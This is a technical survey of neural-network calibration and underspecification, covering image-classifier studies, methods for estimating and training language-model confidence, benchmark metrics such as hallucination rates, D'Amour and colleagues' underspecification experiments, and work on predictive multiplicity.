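Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The newest families were MLP-Mixer and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with a design first made for text. Neither uses convolution, the small sliding filters of earlier image networks. BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, was pretrained on up to 300 million images. They tested the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images, on the corrupted versions used in 2019, and on three sets of natural images: newly collected photographs, artworks showing the same classes, and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

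On ordinary images, all three families were accurate and well calibrated, although Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that accurate networks tended to be overconfident. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were still among the best calibrated after temperature scaling was applied to every model. As in 2019, calibration got worse as the corruptions got stronger, but in these two families it declined so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

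The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference. After temperature scaling, a smaller BiT network had an ECE on ordinary images of 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 on 12.8 million and 0.0185 on 300 million. A larger BiT network had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Network size did not explain it either. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images and better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture matters a great deal. They suspect that doing without convolution helps, but this remains a guess because the families also differ in how they were trained.

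ECE can barely detect differences as small as those between the BiT networks. The study sorted 40,000 pictures into 100 bins of 400. In a bin where confidence and true accuracy are both 50%, chance alone makes them appear to differ by about 2 percentage points on average. At 95% the figure is 0.9 points, so ECE is biased in favour of accurate models. Among the BiT networks, more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. The Brier score and NLL, which need no bins, gave largely the same ranking of families.

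Minderer and colleagues found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary pictures also had the best on natural shifted ones. This seems to contradict the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, where good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. However, the benchmark compared methods applied to the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared networks of different designs. An ordinary test may therefore help an engineer choose a design even if it is a poor guide to choosing a correction. Even this is uncertain, because Abe and colleagues later found little relation between a single network's ECE on ordinary and on shifted data.

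Minderer and colleagues also asked whether to prefer a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. Each could abstain, for a fixed penalty, when its confidence was low. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless it abstained on more than 70% of the images. A much larger gap in calibration could reverse that result.

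### Plex and the attempt to pass every test with one model

By 2021 there were many methods but few fair comparisons, because new methods often looked good only against badly tuned older ones. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) provided tested code for 19 methods on 9 tasks, including photographs, retina scans, abusive comments and requests to a chatbot. Not every method was run on every task, and the collection held 83 combinations in all. The release included trained models and tuning instructions so others could start from a competent version of each method.

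*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used this code to test whether one pretrained model could be reliable across ten types of task, divided into three groups. The first group tests uncertainty, for example by letting the model pass doubtful cases to a person. The second tests accuracy and probabilities on ordinary and shifted data, and the third tests how well the model learns from few examples. The tests used 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for evaluation under shift. Each task used the model's ordinary output, with no scoring rule designed for that task.

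The recipe combined a large pretrained network with two methods described earlier. Some of the later layers used BatchEnsemble, a substitute for an ensemble that uses less computation. The text models ended in SNGP's distance-aware output layer, and the image models ended in a layer that models how noisy the labels are. The largest image model had 325 million parameters and was pretrained on up to 4 billion images. The largest text model had 880 million parameters.

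On shifted images, Plex reduced the average ECE by about 3 percentage points compared with the same pretrained network without the additions. On ordinary images, it roughly halved the ECE, which was already below 2.5%. *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* (Tran and Lakshminarayanan, 2022) reports that the best previous model for each task was usually a specialized one, and that Plex beat these models on many of the 40 datasets.

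The retina scans were the hardest test because they look nothing like the web pictures used in pretraining. The task was to detect diabetic eye disease, and the shifted scans came from different equipment and a different patient population.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar scans | Accuracy, shifted scans | NLL, familiar scans | NLL, shifted scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble trained from scratch | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.25 | 0.92 |
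| Pretrained network, no additions | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Plex | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.28 | 0.45 |

A hospital that tested only on its own scans would have chosen the ensemble, whose probabilities were by far the worst on the other population. Most of the improvement in NLL came from pretraining, and the additions mainly restored accuracy. Every model's confidence, including Plex's, was still partly misleading on the shifted scans. Setting aside the scans a model was least sure of should raise its accuracy on the rest, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell because the model was confident in its remaining mistakes.

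Monte Carlo dropout outperformed Plex on some tasks. It did best on abusive comments, where only about a tenth of the training examples are abusive. It was also better at recognizing chatbot requests that fell just outside the supported services, scoring 0.917 to Plex's 0.890, where 1 is perfect.

The results also weaken the practical case for full ensembles. Moving up one model size took about four times the computing, the same as an ensemble of four, and the larger single model tended to do better. In 2019, ensembles had been compared with single small networks. The loss on the pretraining data had a correlation of −0.98 with the overall reliability score, but calibration followed it much less closely. The results from Tran and colleagues therefore give some reason to expect that better pretrained models will be more accurate under shift, but less reason to expect that their confidence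 will be right.

### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The model is thus a classifier over tokens, but an answer can consist of many tokens and take many forms. Researchers estimate the model's confidence in an answer in three ways.

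The first uses the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Since long answers would score low, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.71. Both figures measure the probability of one particular wording, so they can understate a model's confidence in a fact when it divides its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris". In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out another problem, which arises when the model reasons before answering. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the letter C follows with high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

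The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when a company does not reveal token probabilities, but the percentage depends on how the request is worded, and models tend to give round numbers, as people do. The third is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often it gives the same answer. This resembles measuring disagreement in a deep ensemble, except that all the answers come from one network, so an error that the network makes every time looks like certainty.

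*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared the three on nine models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and three sets of factual questions. The last column below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Right above wrong |
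|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated percentage | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Agreement was clearly best, but it required 100 extra responses per question. The models were small, and the ranking of the other two methods may not hold for larger ones. In a limited comparison of three models, Michael and colleagues also found that stated percentages were slightly better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer tokens.

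### What counts as unfamiliar

The training sets of the 2019 image classifiers were known, so anyone could tell which data were shifted. Pretraining had already made this less clear for Plex. Its "shifted" data differed from the fine-tuning data, but the 4 billion web pictures used in pretraining may well have included similar ones. A language model's pretraining text is larger still and usually secret. It may contain a question about an obscure subject word for word but lack an easy-looking sum. Michael and colleagues suspect that the answers to some of their science questions were in the models' training data.

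Researchers have worked around this in three ways. Some vary the difficulty of questions rather than their familiarity. Some write new questions and keep them private. Others train or correct a model's confidence on one kind of task and test it on another, so the "shift" is relative only to that training or correction. Studies from 2026 use all three approaches and largely replace work from 2022 to 2024 on older models. The earlier work found that models could state reasonable confidence when prompted well, but that training on human preferences distorted their internal probabilities.

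### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

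The models were overconfident mainly on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They were generally underconfident on easier science and reading questions. But these question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a set in which they could change difficulty alone. LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for each guess.

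| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known it in people since the 1970s. It can arise without any special bias towards overconfidence. Here accuracy changes by 82 points between the hardest and easiest questions and confidence by only 46, so confidence must be too high on the hardest questions, too low on the easiest, or both. In the 2019 results, too, corrupting the pictures made them harder to classify, and confidence fell by less than accuracy did.

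The five models that reason at length before answering did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the six others. Across questions, their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. The worst model was Claude Haiku 3, whose stated confidence averaged 80% when its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. The overall figure of 9 points of overconfidence therefore combines two rather different groups, and it depends on how many hard questions the researchers included. The researchers also left out 54 replies hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which may have made the models look a little more confident than they were.

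### Fifteen models and 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, avoided the problem of leaked answers by writing 200 multiple-choice questions and keeping them private. There are 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered everything three times and gave a probability for each answer. Google's newest entry was Gemini 3.1, which predates the Gemini 4 series.

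The researchers calculated a Brier score from the models' stated probabilities. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse, though several of them were reasonably accurate. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was also one of the newest, so calibration does not always improve with each release.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 82.7% right, was not the best calibrated, which was Claude Opus 4.6. But both models scored 0.103, and 200 questions can't separate them. The Brier score also rewards more than calibration, as Murphy's decomposition shows. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, and earned its score partly by giving clearly higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. The failures at the bottom of the table are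 better evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge. So is the single human volunteer, who had a minute per question and access to the internet. The volunteer got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, almost level with the two best models.

On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly gave 25% as their confidence but were right far more than a quarter of the time. Either the wrong options were less plausible than intended, or the models had relevant information that their stated confidence could not reflect. Both explanations imply that the models gave 25% partly by default.

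### Does trained confidence carry over to new tasks?

The most direct successor to the 2019 question is whether confidence trained or corrected on one task remains good on another. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models at Cohere Labs to state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and a reward strengthens the better attempts. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts, the reward for the first estimate is highest at 75%, the success rate. The reward for the second is highest at 100% if that attempt was right and at 0% if it was wrong. A further reward for right answers keeps the model from learning to earn reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

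All the training problems were maths problems with numerical answers. The researchers then tested the second estimate on new maths problems, on graduate-level science (GPQA) and on two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). These are the results for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. The last column shows the Brier score of a forecaster who knew the model's accuracy on each test and gave that number for every answer.

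| Test | Accuracy | ECE, trained only to be right | ECE, CALIBER | Brier score, CALIBER | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Much of the calibration carried over from maths to science and trivia. On SimpleQA, where the model got almost every answer wrong, its confidence was still off by 40 points. Training only for right answers had made calibration worse on every test, and on SimpleQA it had produced almost full confidence in answers that were nearly all wrong.

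Asking for confidence only before reasoning gave nearly the same ECE on maths, 0.023, but those estimates ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 50.8% of the time, barely above chance. They were another case of forecasts that are well calibrated but almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues used the maths test to choose which version of each model to keep, so the maths figures are slightly too favourable, but this does not affect the comparison on the other three tests.

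Zollo and colleagues' method, BASC, needs no right answers at all. It works in four steps:

1. For each practice question, the model answers twice, and the program records only whether the answers agree.
2. A small model learns to predict this agreement from the network's internal state after the first answer.
3. On further questions, the program groups answers with similar predictions and replaces each prediction with the group's actual rate of agreement.
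4. In use, the model answers once, and the corrected prediction serves as its confidence.

Comparisons are much more informative when averaged over many questions. If second answers agree in 70 of 100 cases where the prediction was about 90%, the corrected confidence is 70%. A simpler version skips the second step and corrects the token probabilities directly. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only predictions of agreement, and it holds only if new questions come from the same source as the practice questions.

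The table shows ECE when the practice questions came from the same task as the test and when they came from a different task of the same general kind.

| Source of confidence | Maths, same task | Maths, other task | Facts, same task | Facts, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
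| Learned prediction of agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 new samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Correcting the token probabilities was the better method for factual questions when the practice questions came from the same task, but with practice questions from another maths task it was worse than no correction. Temperature scaling had failed in the same way on the scrambled advertising data in 2019. The learned prediction was less affected by the change of task, although in maths it lost nearly all its advantage over the raw probabilities. Agreement hardly changed, because it is measured afresh on each question and doesn't use the practice questions. It is the method in this comparison most similar to a deep ensemble and, like an ensemble, it needs many times the computing.

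### How often models guess

Another widely quoted measure is what Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calls the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In late 2026 the three lowest rates in the firm's rankings were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The current version of the test, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions with open answers, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

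The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because the model never gives a probability. Suppose one model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 20% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group and 10 of the second right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it declined no questions. A second model answers the first 50 questions with 100% confidence, gets the same 45 right, and declines the rest. Its rate is only 9%, or 5 wrong answers out of the 55 questions it didn't answer correctly, although it is overconfident by 10 points whenever it answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

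The firm also publishes a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, it argued that counting only right answers encourages models to attempt every question. Under the net score, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) points on average, so answering raises the expected score only if p is above 50%. If a model follows this rule, a refusal shows that its confidence was below one half, but a doctor or engineer for whom errors do more or less harm than the score assumes would need to know the model's actual confidence.

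## What underspecification means, shown in three simple models

Calibration methods take a trained model and try to make its confidence match its error rate. D'Amour and colleagues studied an earlier step, in which training produces one of many models that perform equally well on the held-out test. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version of their 2020 paper in 2022. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Way We Train AI is Fundamentally Flawed* (2020), D'Amour's first investigation grew until dozens of Google researchers from seven teams were examining systems for image recognition, language and disease prediction. The paper's coauthors also included the Stanford statistician Andrea Montanari and physicians from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and two Indian eye hospitals.

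"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" makes two claims. The first is that a training pipeline that checks only held-out performance can't be relied on to return a model that behaves as required elsewhere, even if it could return one. The second is that this problem is common in modern machine learning and has practical consequences. Three simple models support the first claim, and experiments with deep networks in vision, medicine and language support the claim that the problem is common.

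### Models that a test cannot tell apart

A mathematical problem is underspecified when several solutions satisfy it equally well. For example, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, including (3, 7) and (5, 5), so it determines the sum of x and y but not their difference.

In machine learning, let F be the set of functions that a network design can compute, and P the training distribution. The risk of a model f is its average loss on new examples from P:

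R(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

A held-out test estimates this number. The models that matter are those with nearly the lowest risk:

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

Here R_min is the lowest risk that any model in F reaches, and ε is a small tolerance. D'Amour and colleagues describe F* in words and do not give a value for ε. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many distinct members of F*. In the journal version, they define the pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial time series, lists the pipeline's parts as the data, the preprocessing, the class of functions, the optimizer and the validation protocol.

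Having many such models is harmless in itself. Renumbering a network's hidden units, for example, rearranges its weights without changing its predictions. It becomes a problem when members of F* differ in something the user needs. In a Google blog post, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), lead authors D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Whatever the pipeline doesn't enforce may depend on the random seed, the order of the data or even the hardware.

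Underspecification and data shift usually cause problems in combination, though MIT Technology Review suggested that underspecification could be an even bigger problem than data shift. By definition, members of F* have nearly the same average loss on the training distribution. Their differences therefore appear only when the data shift, or when someone checks a property that the average hides, such as accuracy for one group of patients.

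### Structural failures

A model with a good test score can also fail in use because its training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure and contrast it with underspecification. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected, so ink was a sign of cancer in the training photographs. The doctors may also have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so the ink may have added information that the rest of the picture lacked. But software that helps make the diagnosis has to work before anyone has marked the lesion.

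Suppose a network can reach 85% accuracy from the lesion alone and 90% if it also uses the ink. A network that ignores the ink then falls outside F*, and a pipeline that selects for the best held-out score will reject it. Retraining with a new seed or adding more photographs of the same kind produces another network that relies on the ink.

Now suppose the lesion alone is enough for 90%, and the ink repeats what the lesion shows. A network that relies partly on ink can get the same score as one that ignores it, so both belong to F*, and chance may decide which one the engineer gets. This underspecified failure is easier to fix in one respect than a structural one, because the engineer can insist on a network that ignores ink without losing held-out accuracy. To fix a structural failure, the engineer has to accept a lower score or change the data. The X-ray networks that could identify the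 hospital had at least a structural problem, since that information improved their score on the ordinary test.

Retraining helps distinguish structural failures, which recur in every retrained model, from failures caused by underspecification, which vary between models. Differences between retrained networks are clear evidence of underspecification, but a shared failure is harder to interpret. The behaviour behind it may improve the fit to the data, or the training method may favour the same few members of F* every time. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It describes a method that trains several models and forces each to find different predictive features, most of which standard training missed. Variation between seeds is therefore better treated as a minimum estimate of how much a pipeline leaves undetermined.

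### An epidemic in its first two weeks

The first of the three models is a standard description of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and the rest, who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. D is the average number of days a person stays infectious.

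Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from the case counts, but not β or D separately, just as x + y = 10 gives only the sum of x and y.

What happens later depends on both numbers. Let s and i be the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and let R be β × D, the number of people whom one case infects at the start. Dividing the second equation by the first gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(Rs). If almost everyone is susceptible at the beginning, the solution is i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R. Infections peak when new cases just balance recoveries, at s = 1/R, so

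peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

For illustration, take three diseases that all grow at 0.3 per day, each starting with 10 infected people in a city of a million. (These are not the paper's own figures.)

| Transmission rate β | Duration D | R | Infected on day 14 | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 per day | 1 day | 1.3 | 659 | 3% |
| 0.5 per day | 5 days | 2.5 | 666 | 23% |
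| 0.4 per day | 10 days | 4 | 666 | 40% |

After two weeks the counts differ by about 1%, far less than the errors in real case reports. The peaks range from about 29,000 to about 403,000 people, so hospitals could be busy at the low end and overwhelmed at the high end.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated a full epidemic with these equations, then used gradient descent to fit β and D to the number of infected people up to an early cut-off. Two of the fits matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The result depended on the starting value of D. Every pair of values with the right growth rate fits the early data equally well, and gradient descent stops when it can't reduce the error further, so the starting point largely determines which pair it finds.

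The researchers fitted the same equations that generated the data, and the true values of β and D were among the possible answers, so the form of the model was correct. Better case counts from the same two weeks would determine the growth rate more precisely but would barely narrow the range of plausible values for D. Similarly, no amount of data from the first place could reveal the hidden switch in Young's example. Epidemiologists get around this problem with D by using outside information, for instance by following patients to see how long they stay infectious.

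D'Amour and colleagues also found that when they fit the model many times from random starting values, the spread of the forecasts depended heavily on the distribution from which they drew those values. This limits the use of such an ensemble to measure uncertainty. A wide spread would correctly indicate that the data don't determine the peak, but its width would partly reflect the engineer's choice of distribution and couldn't be read as a probability.

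### Two networks with equal errors and different weak spots

The epidemic model has only two unknowns. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit the examples perfectly. The second model is a simplified network of this kind that D'Amour and colleagues could analyse mathematically:

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

The first layer's weights, in the matrix W, are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights θ. The function σ is a nonlinear operation such as the ReLU. The correct answers are a linear function of the inputs with no noise. When there are more output weights than examples, training produces the smallest θ that fits every example exactly, as gradient descent does if it starts from zero. For a given training set, the random draw of W is then the only arbitrary choice that affects the model.

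The researchers calculated what happens as the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples all grow in fixed proportion. Any two draws of W give models with the same held-out error. But for each draw, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples that model's mean squared error while barely affecting a model from another draw.

A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. The correct answer is x₁. Model A predicts x₁ + 0.1x₂ and model B predicts x₁ + 0.1x₃, where all the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.1² × 1 = 0.01. If we add 1.41 to x₂ in every example, the average of x₂² rises from 1 to 1 + 1.41², or about 3, so model A's error rises to about 0.03. Model B doesn't use x₂, so its error stays at 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, a typical example has a length of about √1,000, or 32, so the shift moves it by less than 5% of its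 length.

The held-out test can't reveal this weak spot because it measures only the size of a model's errors, and the two models' errors differ only in direction. The researchers chose the direction of the shift with full knowledge of W, as an attacker might, so it is an open question how often such a shift would occur naturally. In the 1,000-input case, a shift of the same length in a random direction would raise model A's error by only about 0.2% on average. The calculation proves that every model of this kind has a weakness that other, equally accurate models don't share, but it doesn't prove that shifts in real data will expose it.

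### Genetic scores in a second population

The third model is a polygenic risk score, studied with real data and a naturally occurring distribution shift. It predicts a trait from a person's DNA by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Such scores are often less accurate in populations other than the one used to build them.

People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that affects the trait can be almost interchangeable in the data with several that have no effect. A common approach is to group highly correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. Which one is kept hardly matters within the training population, but it can matter a great deal in other populations because the correlations differ. Suppose a variant with no effect has a correlation of 0.95 with the one that affects the trait. It then captures 0.95², or about 90%, of that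 variant's predictive value. In a population where the correlation is only 0.5, it captures 25%. A score that used the variant with the real effect would avoid this loss.

D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British collection of genetic and health data, to predict the pressure inside the eye. They built 1,000 predictors, each with a different choice of representatives, and tested them on held-out British participants and on a group they labelled "non-British". The predictors performed about equally well on the British data but varied far more on the other group. One predictor used representatives selected by the standard rule of PLINK, a widely used genetics program. It did slightly better than the predictors with randomly chosen representatives on the British data, but no better than the rest on the "non-British" group.

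The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking in both and 0 would mean no relation. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, whichever of two predictors did better on the British test would also do better on the "non-British" test about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The figure is so low partly because of the design. The 1,000 predictors performed so similarly on the British data that much of their order there may be noise, which weakens any correlation. The British test was nearly useless for choosing among these good predictors, but a good predictor may still do better abroad than a bad one. Underspecification also explains only the differences between the predictors. If all 1,000 lost accuracy on the second group, the shared loss would need another explanation.

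### Rashomon and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew long before 2020 that different models can fit the same data equally well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the observation to a 1989 book by McCullagh and Nelder. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. He considered choosing the best five of 30 variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest. He printed three equations that might result, which had almost no variables in common, so each implied that different variables mattered.

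Breiman had also trained one small neural network 100 times on simple data, each time with new random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. This was a small version of the Google experiments, though D'Amour (2021) admits in *Revisiting Rashomon* to noticing it only after the project was finished.

The effect worried Breiman mainly because people draw conclusions from models. If equally good models differ on which variables matter, no single one of them can establish how nature works. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a statistician then can't determine which model generated the data. D'Amour compares this to the identification problem in causal research, where several causal explanations can fit the same observations.

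*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) focuses on the people affected by predictions rather than on explanations. A problem has predictive multiplicity if models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same cases. The paper defines two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching to a single competing model could change.

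They calculated both for the COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants in the United States reoffended. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about over 17% of the people, and 44% would get a different prediction from at least one such model. Someone classed as likely to reoffend could reasonably ask why the court used this model rather than another that was about as good.

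Marx and colleagues also proved that discrepancy can't exceed 2R + ε, where R is the best model's error rate and ε is how much higher a competitor's error rate may be. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model is wrong 5% of the time and a competitor may be wrong 6% of the time, they disagree on at most 11% of cases.

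D'Amour and colleagues also asked how equally accurate models behave on data unlike the test data, and studied this in networks close to those that companies use. Earlier work on deep ensembles had already used the differences between separately trained networks, but mostly to improve predictions. The Google group treated these differences as a defect in the pipeline, because users often receive only one network and have no reason to suspect that another seed would have produced a different one.

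Later papers still use these terms loosely. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists underspecification and random seeds as separate sources of multiplicity, whereas D'Amour and colleagues change the seed to reveal underspecification. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, uses "multiplicity" for any practically important difference in behaviour between equally good models, including conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

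Greater accuracy isn't enough to remove these problems, because even a model that predicts nature almost perfectly may not work the way nature does. D'Amour argued in 2021 that as networks grew larger over the previous decade, they did well on tests in ever more ways, some of them bizarre. Marx and colleagues' result helps to explain why the problems can persist. Two classifiers that are each right 99% of the time on the training distribution can disagree on at most 2% of it. On shifted data, the limit depends on their error rates there, which the ordinary test doesn't measure.

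## Experiments with retrained models in vision, medicine and language

The simplified network and the genetic scores showed that equally accurate models can differ on shifted data. To find out how often this happens in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks for photographs, retina scans, skin conditions, hospital records and English text. Networks with nearly equal scores on the held-out test often differed clearly in other properties that users need. The evidence is strong for photographs and language and weakest for skin conditions. Later researchers found a similar pattern in speech recognition, and others have tracked how language models with different seeds diverge during training.

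### The protocol and three kinds of stress test

The experiments follow the same four steps:

1. Train several models with one pipeline, changing only an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed.
2. Check that their held-out performance is practically equal.
3. Run each model on stress tests, which check a required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure.
4. Compare how much the models' results vary, and in what way.

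A pipeline looks underspecified if the results vary much more on the stress test than on the held-out test. The problem is worse if neither the held-out score nor another stress test predicts which models will do well. D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the variation is systematic. For example, if models that started from the same pretrained network behave alike, the differences between groups are unlikely to be measurement noise.

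A stratified test, one of three kinds of stress test, divides the ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and measures performance in each. If a group makes up 5% of the test data, a model can lose 10 points of accuracy on that group while its overall accuracy falls by only half a point.

A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as scans from a camera not used for the training images. A contrastive test uses matched pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "he" instead of "she", and measures how much the output changes. It can reveal what a model relies on even where its accuracy stays the same. Medical researchers have used the same three categories, for instance in the prostate cancer study *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025).

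| Task | Models | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, trained from scratch | 50 | Corrupted pictures, unusual views |
| Photographs, pretrained | 30 | The same |
| Eye disease | 10 | Unseen camera type |
| Skin conditions | 10 | Groups by estimated skin type |
| Kidney injury | 15 | Altered test times and laboratory orders |
| English text | 100 per task | Changed gender, misleading sentence pairs |

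### Photographs

For the largest vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet using ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer design, and varied only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a BiT network pretrained on 300 million images. The November 2020 version of their paper gives the average accuracies below, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. The four corruptions are at their strongest level.

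| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test pictures, sampling noise is far too small to explain this difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks would be about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated pictures and half a point apart on ordinary ones.

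D'Amour and Heller wrote in their blog post that performance on some corruptions varied by "orders of magnitude" more than on the ordinary test. That slightly overstates the difference for the corruptions in the table. The variation is one order of magnitude larger for pixelation, slightly under one order of magnitude larger for contrast and motion blur, and about three times larger for brightness. Their chart also tracks one arbitrarily chosen network across the corruptions. Its rank on one poorly predicts its rank on the others, so a company that expects pixelated pictures can't rely on a test with blurred ones.

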